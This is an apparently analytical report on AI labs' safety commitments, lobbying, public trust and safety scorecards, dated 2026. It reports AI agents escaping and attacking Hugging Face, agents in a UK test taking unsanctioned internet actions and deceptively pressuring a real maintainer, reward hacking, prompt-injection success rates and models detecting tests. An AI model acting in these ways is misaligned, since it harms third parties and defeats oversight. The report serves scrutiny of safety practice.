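| Meta | Opposed | Called the signed law a positive step | — | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban | Tens of millions of dollars to political groups of its own |
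| xAI | Elon Musk, its head, said California should probably pass it | — | — | — | — |

Anthropic's record fits the sincerity explanation best, though SB 53, which it supported, required little change from it. Anthropic already published a safety framework and system cards, so the law mostly obliged its competitors to do the same. Either sincerity or self-interest could explain that support. Its qualified support for SB 1047, which would have bound Anthropic more tightly, is better evidence of sincerity, although the bill's author had by then accepted several of Anthropic's amendments.

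OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with its warnings. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. The following year OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should make the rules. Its opposition also counts against the simplest version of the rival-burden explanation. Meta complained that the bill would be especially hard on open models, because it could hold developers responsible for what others did with them. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to burden open-weight competitors, it would have had a good reason to support the bill. It seems more likely that OpenAI did not want California to regulate it.

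OpenAI changed course after the Hugging Face attack. On 21 August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. No major lab had asked for changes to the law before, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). California's rules as written had not required disclosure of the agents' escape or the attack.

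OpenAI may have learned from a frightening mistake, and its request would increase its own legal exposure. But it wanted to cover only conduct that could get past an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI had already admitted to an incident of that kind, so it had less to hide than a lab with an undisclosed one. Constantin notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. By August, OpenAI may have found a stronger law attractive because it would put rivals under the same scrutiny.

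Leading the Future announced in 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature. OpenAI welcomed the law when New York's governor signed it. Brockman funds Leading the Future as an individual and may disagree with OpenAI, but voters could reasonably see little difference between him and his company.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

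In June, Amodei called for the government to be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his September essay, he argues that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed what a more capable group with the same faults might do. He fears that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

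His plan has three steps, none of which would stop labs from training new models. First, labs would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees to check whether labs follow their own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

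Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and by November Amodei said it had begun working with them. The rest of the plan depends on others. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. That is a sensible reason to coordinate, but it means a lab gives up much less by supporting a joint slowdown than by slowing down alone. By the costly-signal test, Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators is therefore better evidence of its sincerity than its support for a general slowdown.

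Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which does not commit xAI to anything. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Zuckerberg was the main dissenter. He suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His position deserves consideration because, if the delay really was about safety, Meta accepted a competitive disadvantage without asking its competitors to do the same.

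Altman's other remarks make his agreement harder to interpret. According to Hiltzik, he told Politico that autumn that he favoured a "lighter touch" in regulation and that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Anyone who wants both a slower frontier and light regulation has to trust the companies to slow down voluntarily.

President Trump rejected a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto, and his administration worries that China would use any pause to catch up. Amodei takes that worry seriously and proposes to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China while American labs slow down. Chinese critics object to these controls. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", and Observer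 reports Chinese concern about a coordinated effort to hold the country back. Amodei cannot easily satisfy both governments, because the chip controls that might reassure Washington make Beijing more suspicious.

Competition advocates have a different objection, that antitrust law would normally treat an agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly as a conspiracy against customers. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. But he also wants companies to start setting standards together voluntarily, since laws take time. Von Thun would rather have public authorities define safety, and cites the European Union's AI Act as a model. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, adds that product liability and other long-standing laws already apply to AI, so labs should stop talking as if no laws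 covered them.

In his November essay, Amodei answered some of this by proposing legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also claimed that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only in part, saying that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term. Rules that would slow Anthropic as much as its rivals are hard to explain as marketing. If Congress takes them up, Anthropic's lobbying on the details will be a much better test than the essay.

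### What the public thinks

Most Americans share the labs' fears about AI but distrust the people who run the labs. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies, 3% said a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none at all. The poll also found 86% support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

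In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. More respondents thought slowing AI development would be a good thing (55%) than a bad thing (13%). The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives a margin of error of three points, so the rise could be noise.

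In a poll published on 8 October by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, as Labow (2026) also reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The published results did not include a question about trust in the companies.

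None of these polls can show that the labs' warnings have backfired. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but nobody knows what they would have thought of the companies without that news. They had also just heard about AI agents escaping over the summer. Distrust may also come from worries about jobs, or from a general dislike of technology billionaires.

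Low trust in the labs also doesn't necessarily mean that people disbelieve their warnings. Someone who believes a company is building a machine that might kill everyone has good reason to distrust that company. The polls are rather encouraging if the labs wanted people to take the danger seriously and demand outside checks, but dismal if they wanted to look like the responsible people to leave in charge.

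### Whether owning up earns trust

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of AI labs' warnings about catastrophic risk. Such an experiment would have to compare similar people who heard the same facts about a company after the company volunteered them, heard them after an outsider exposed them, or never heard them. The nearest evidence comes from courtrooms, corporate crises and paid advice.

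Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, gave students versions of a simulated trial in which the opposing side revealed a damaging fact, the side it damaged revealed it first, or the fact never came up. Volunteering the fact, which lawyers call "stealing thunder", reduced the harm it did in both a criminal and a civil case, apparently because it made the side that volunteered it seem more credible.

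The effect also appears outside court. In *Stealing Thunder*, Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) had people read about a company in a crisis. Readers considered the company more credible if it broke the news itself, and those who found it more credible also tended to think the crisis less severe. This is a problem if disclosure is meant to inform the public, because a company that honestly reports a risk can also reduce justified alarm about it.

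But the tactic can fail if the audience recognises it. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited*, found that the benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer told mock jurors that the other side had used the tactic on them. Critics of AI labs do something similar when they call a warning public relations. If the result carries over, that accusation could reduce the trust that labs gain from candour, even where it is wrong.

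The courtroom studies also concern specific bad facts, such as a defendant's criminal record. Disclosing such a fact is much more like a lab reporting its own incident than predicting a catastrophe. A forecast that AI might destroy humanity does not pre-empt an embarrassing revelation, because there is nothing for a journalist to uncover.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can do harm. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly from a distance. Advisers who had a better look gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the volunteers guessed accurately, and others when the volunteers guessed too high. When the conflicted advisers had to disclose how they were paid, they inflated their suggestions further, from an average of about $20 to about $24. The volunteers discounted the advice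 by far too little, and their guesses were worse than they would have been without the disclosure.

The researchers suggested that the advisers may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice, and may have felt freer to mislead people who had received fair warning. A lab that says it profits from AI and then assures the public that its models are safe could be tempted in both ways. Whether labs behave this way is unknown, and a company with a reputation to protect may be more careful than a volunteer advising a stranger once.

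*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) later found a more useful effect of disclosure when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who knew they would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, and gave better advice as a result. A lab cannot avoid the conflict that comes from profiting from its own models, but it can let outsiders help judge whether they are safe.

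## Do labs that speak openly about catastrophic risk behave more safely?

Researchers have graded AI companies on safety several times since 2023. The labs that warn most about catastrophe usually score highest, though their marks are mediocre. But the graders rely heavily on what companies publish, so a lab can raise its score just by writing more about what it does. When outsiders test the models themselves, the labs that warn most lead less consistently.

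### Three scorecards

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed how well the 16 companies that eventually signed the eight White House commitments of 2023 had kept them. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it had done what the indicator describes. News reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count.

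The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. The abstract gives an average of 17% for this, while the detailed results give 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which is listed among eleven companies with a zero in the introduction but has full marks in the results table. The abstract of the conference version by Wang and colleagues also gives an overall average of 52%, not 53%, but neither discrepancy affects the top labs.

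Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements before the team discussed the rest. Some commitments were so vague that they were hard to score. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Other companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because none of their models produced either.

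Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded companies' promises rather than their actions in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, and scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company clearly states the most risk it will accept. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something.

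Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%, the lowest score. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They assessed a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026, so its score may since have changed.

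The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered public evidence and companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted their letter grades to points and averaged them.

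In the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which the institute still featured on its website in early December, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also led the edition from the previous December, *AI Safety Index* (2025), with almost the same scores.

The table shows the companies that appear in at least two of the scorecards. A dash means that the scorecard left the company out.

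| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments | Stelling and colleagues: safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute: overall score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | — |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | — |
| xAI | — | 16% | 0.65 |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | — |
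| Cohere | 43% | 8% | — |

### How far the rankings agree

The rankings are fairly similar. Eight companies have scores for both the White House commitments and their frameworks, and the rank correlation between the two is about 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both scored five companies and ranked them in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind, which are only one point apart on SaferAI's scale, swap places.

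This agreement among the three graders is weaker evidence than it looks, because they often read the same company reports, and their agreement doesn't confirm that those reports are true. For its section on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute also took its indicators and much of its evidence from SaferAI, though its own panel did the grading.

None of the scorecards counts warnings, but support for a pause is a rough measure, and by that measure the labs that warn most score highest. By the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on their competitors stopping too. These labs hold the top three places among the nine companies in the institute's index,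 which would happen one time in 84 if the ranking were random. Mistral, whose leaders often play down the most severe risks, came last.

xAI is an exception. Despite Musk's support for SB 1047 and for Amodei's call to slow down, the company fell from fourth place to seventh between the two editions of the index, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. A chief executive who takes the risk seriously, or says he does, evidently does not guarantee that his company will spend much on reducing it.

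The institute itself concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", because the public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match how their companies compete and lobby. It also criticises the four highest-ranked labs for weakening earlier promises to pause.

Openness about catastrophic risk is also different from general transparency. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers matters such as training data and computing power. IBM leads it with 95 points out of 100, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are in the middle, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

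### Credit for publishing

A scorecard that counts published evidence can measure disclosure rather than safety. Suppose one lab carries out 18 of 30 good practices and publishes evidence of all 18, while another carries out 24 and publishes evidence of only 12. The first lab will score 60% and the second 40%, even though the second does more. If labs that warn about risk also tend to publish more, they will score well whether or not they are safer.

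This problem affects all three scorecards. Seven of the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues used directly measure whether a company reports something publicly, and a company can earn points on the others only by publishing what it does. Yet apart from public reporting, the commitments did not require companies to publish proof that they had kept them. A company may have a good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights, since the description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that companies made these promises publicly to earn the public's trust, and could usually disclose more without harming themselves.

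The Future of Life Institute's index gives companies direct credit for warning about catastrophe. One indicator measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk and tell outside audiences about it. Another records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The five companies that answered the 2026 survey ranked above the four that did not. xAI failed to answer for the first time, so its low rank may mean that it had become less safe or only that the panel knew less about it.

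In *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), the Future of Life Institute attributed the gap between the leading labs and the others partly to limited disclosure. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

But the direct credit for openness does not explain the whole ranking. The top four companies stay in the same order if we leave out the institute's information-sharing grades and average the other five areas. That weakens the simplest version of the complaint, though the grades in those five areas also depend heavily on company documents.

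Publishing can reflect or encourage real safety work, since a lab cannot easily report detailed results from a test it never ran, and California can penalise it for breaking its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues did not check whether companies followed their frameworks, and they note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising in its framework to share test results.

### Other explanations

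Large companies have more staff to write policies and reports. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum's members include some of the richest companies in the world, and the forum publishes technical reports to help them meet their commitments. Nine or sixteen companies are too few to separate the effect of warning about risk from the effects of size, wealth and forum membership.

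The seven companies that signed the White House commitments first scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies may have scored well because they were already careful and found the commitments easy to make, rather than because the commitments made them more careful.

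SaferAI tried to reduce larger companies' advantage by grading only frameworks, and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. But Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had contributed to writing G42's framework. A company that knows what a grader values can write a document that scores well. Writing to a grader's criteria may be a sensible way to improve safety frameworks, but it makes the score less useful for comparing companies.

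The graders' opinions may also shape the results. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes, the Future of Life Institute has long wanted aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of its panellists have similar concerns. One of the six areas they grade is "existential safety", meaning whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that might surpass humans. A company whose leaders doubt that such AI is coming will score badly there, whatever it does about ordinary harms.

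Still, the panel showed the labs little leniency for sharing its beliefs. Anthropic, the highest-ranked lab, received only a D+ for existential safety, and panellists criticised its military work. The panel's expertise is also a reason to take its grades seriously, since few people who have spent years studying safety practices lack strong views about AI risk. However, the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether the experts agreed.

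Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models. It told Axios that its customers can build in whatever controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe. This is a fair complaint about measures that reward a company for keeping control of its model, but a less convincing defence of the models themselves, which outsiders can and do test.

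Some biases make careful labs look worse. Suppose one lab's agents misbehave ten times in a year and the lab notices eight, while another lab's agents misbehave thirty times and it notices three. If both report everything they notice, the first lab will report nearly three times as many incidents, although its agents misbehave a third as often. One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators covers publicly reported incidents and how companies responded to them, so a lab's candour can raise its marks for transparency while also adding to its list of known failures.

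### What outsiders find when they test the models

Despite its high scores, Anthropic did badly in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. In late July 2026 the institute ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with AI agents based on several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them against real people. Agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

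Scientific American reports that the institute used seven models and that both of Sol's actions came from a single run. That leaves nine runs for Mythos 5 and none for the other five models. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get a software project's maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. The institute called this its clearest example so far of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

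These counts alone do not give a rate of misbehavior for each model. If the institute had divided the 122 runs evenly, Mythos 5 would have had 17 or 18 of them and would have misbehaved in about half. With 60 runs, its rate would be 15%. A model with only a few runs might have had a clean record by luck.

The conditions also differed from ordinary use. The institute tested models with safety filters turned off and deliberately gave the agents internet access, so they did not need to break out of a sandbox. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the institute says that it knows of no real-world harm and is unsure how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. A weaker model might have caused less trouble only because it could not carry out such a plan.

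A second independent tester reported similar behaviour by Anthropic and OpenAI models on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Neither report shows that these labs are more careless than others, since a lab can only get a bad result if someone tests its models this way. But the British results do show that a lab can be at or near the top of every major ranking of safety policies and still build a model that behaves badly in a realistic exercise.

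Newer tests are more favourable to the labs that warn most. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. The reward-hacking rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

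Google did much better on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers compromised its Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time, the best result, and Anthropic's models were close behind. An open-weight Nvidia model had the worst result, at 94.3%. A company can therefore have one of the worst results on one test and the best on another, partly because its models differ. Gray Swan also found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate, which counts against Mistral's argument, although the tracker doesn't cover controls that a business might add.

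The tracker is better evidence about models than the scorecards, because a company cannot improve its result by publishing more. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But a model that rarely cheats on a benchmark may still come from a lab with poor security or weak internal controls.

The "current harms" grades in the Future of Life Institute's index come closer to measuring results than its other grades do. They use several safety benchmarks from outside researchers, and evidence about privacy, incidents and military work. Anthropic leads in this category too, with a B-. But the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published safety framework, each received a C-, while Meta, which has one and ranks above both overall, received a D-. Among the lower-ranked companies, a published policy seems to be a poor guide to how a company's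 models perform.

OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's released models in the summer of 2025 and published the results. This was useful because each had to let a rival report its faults, though each also had a commercial interest in how the other looked. But both labs warn about catastrophic risk, so comparing them cannot show whether labs that warn are safer than labs that do not.

### What a fair test would need

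A fair test would start by measuring how openly each lab speaks about catastrophic risk. Researchers could collect executives' speeches, company posts and testimony from a fixed period, then have people who don't know the labs' safety records rate them for openness. The ratings should separate general warnings from admissions about a lab's own products.

Outsiders would then have to test every lab's models on the same tasks, including models from labs that did not volunteer. They should report results with and without the safety filters, because customers use the filtered product while a lab's own staff may not. They should also compare models that are about equally capable of doing damage.

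By the usual statistical standards, testers need roughly 430 runs of each model to distinguish one that misbehaves in 5% of runs from one that misbehaves in 10%. The AI Security Institute's 122 runs were enough to reveal a serious problem, but too few to rank seven models.

The tasks must also resemble real use and include deliberate attacks. Some models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. On one benchmark described in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned good safety ratings in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when people tried to trick it into misbehaving.

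Well-behaved models would be only partial evidence that a lab operates safely. Inspectors would also need to use the same checklist at every lab to check security, internal testing and how staff respond to warning signs. They would need to know how much of its agents' work each lab monitors, so that they could compare incidents per thousand hours of monitored work instead of raw counts.

Even with perfect measurements, researchers would have only about a dozen companies to study. They could learn more by following each lab over several years to see whether its conduct improves after it becomes more open, or gets worse after it stops talking about risk. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could collect some of this evidence, but researchers will have nothing to compare it with unless labs that seldom warn about catastrophe admit evaluators too.

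## What happened to voluntary promises when keeping them became costly?

A lab can easily promise to stop if a future model reaches a certain level of danger. The promise becomes hard to keep when a model comes close to that level, because the lab must then pay for safeguards, delay a product or change the promise. Since 2023, AI labs have done all three. They have mostly loosened their commitments about future models, but they have also held back models and training runs, often when their written frameworks did not clearly require it.

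### The Seoul promise and its first tests

The sixteen companies that promised safety frameworks at Seoul in 2024 also agreed to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds, and they made no exception for a company whose rivals were less careful.

But each company chose its own thresholds, and it could revise its approach to this promise too, as long as it explained the change publicly. A company could therefore comply by changing the threshold.

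xAI set an unusually clear limit in August 2025, six months after its deadline for publishing a framework. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on monitoring by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do.

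In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. Gallagher argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. But it argued that its framework's wording was ambiguous, and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to measure that ability, and no independent body could decide before release whether the safeguards were required.

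Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves a model's performance. That same month, its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later said it had also run new ones. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, so Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Outsiders had no published evaluation with which to check this.

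### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

Anthropic made the most explicit promise to stop. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the rules for handling dangerous germs. Each higher level required stricter security and controls on use. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the relevant level.

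To support the pledge, the policy committed Anthropic to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. Anthropic would design the tests to give early warning, and manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also refused to treat its rivals' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. It would loosen its rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

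In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" these protocols and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable aspect.

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, a footnote now allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would also press the US government to act.

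Anthropic dropped one narrower promise and weakened another in the spring of 2025. In March it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), danger levels did not fall neatly into a sequence, and misuse was more likely to come from users getting round a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. Those reasons are plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the security standard just before it had to meet it, when it activated ASL-3 for the first time later in May.

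After these revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained its main pledge, "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing ASL-3 protections, but stronger measures, such as security that could stop state-backed thieves, are now recommendations.

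Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it keeps a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Neither promise applies if even one competitor without strong safety measures is close behind.

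In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, with its overall assessment of the danger from its models and its reasons for proceeding. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

### Karnofsky's explanation and the replies

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy before it had to pause development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old pledge was also making it harder for Anthropic to judge its own models honestly.

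People generally understood the higher safety levels to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it that quickly without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff who declared that a model had reached one of those levels could therefore do the company enormous damage.

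He also thought the public would gain little from such a declaration, because the evidence would probably be too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to stop. A lab can go a long time without being able to show whether a risk is low or high. After activating ASL-3, Anthropic spent more than nine months looking for firmer evidence on biological weapons, including through a randomised trial, and still could not say that the risk was high.

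According to Karnofsky, who felt it himself, the result was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. A Risk Report should be easier to write honestly, because a frank conclusion no longer triggers a shutdown.

His account deserves some weight because it is embarrassing and outsiders would have struggled to discover it. But it also helps justify a change he wanted, so giving it was not entirely against his interests.

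One reply is that if the penalty for crossing a threshold tempts staff to deny that they have crossed it, an outsider should decide. Anthropic removed the penalty instead. Version 3.0 requires outside review of Risk Reports only for extremely capable models, and only when the public version leaves out important information. Karnofsky says that suitable reviewers are hard to find and that the practice is experimental. Gallagher would go further and have an outside body write the standards, as happens in accounting, because an audit achieves little if the company has written undemanding rules for itself.

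Other critics object to the broken promise itself. In TheZvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka says it was right to abandon the old policy, which he calls "obviously unworkable", but that people who break promises should still be held accountable. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he concedes that it was easy to think Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

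Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They worried that releasing a model alongside a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause much less alarm than a pause. They later accepted the change because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also think that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

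Karnofsky makes a good case that the old pledge distorted Anthropic's judgement, but a weaker case for removing the pledge before anyone had tried letting someone other than Anthropic make that judgement.

### Clauses about rivals at other labs

Other labs had already made their promises depend on what competitors did. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than its rival's.

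Google DeepMind was vaguer in its revised framework of February 2025, writing that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. In a framework published the same month, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reaches its "critical" level. But a model reaches that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta's model could stay below it if a rival had an equally dangerous one.

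OpenAI's version is the easiest of the three to hold a company to, because it requires the company to announce that it is using the clause. All three reverse the position Anthropic took in 2023. They also mean that one careless release could lead several labs to loosen their safeguards at once.

### When labs held back

Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 are the clearest case of a written framework working as intended. The policy then in force required Anthropic to show that a new model was comfortably below the danger threshold. Anthropic could no longer show this for biological and chemical weapons, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that the model had reached that threshold. It tightened security against theft and added classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

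Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something very like the policy, because so many teams had to cooperate. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort. Anthropic (2026) says it put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost and has been improving them since.

In April 2026 Anthropic's managers chose to offer Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. The company's policy did not require this restriction. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the policy had removed all references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. The restriction presumably cost Anthropic sales, though it also advertised how powerful the model was. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in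 over fifteen countries.

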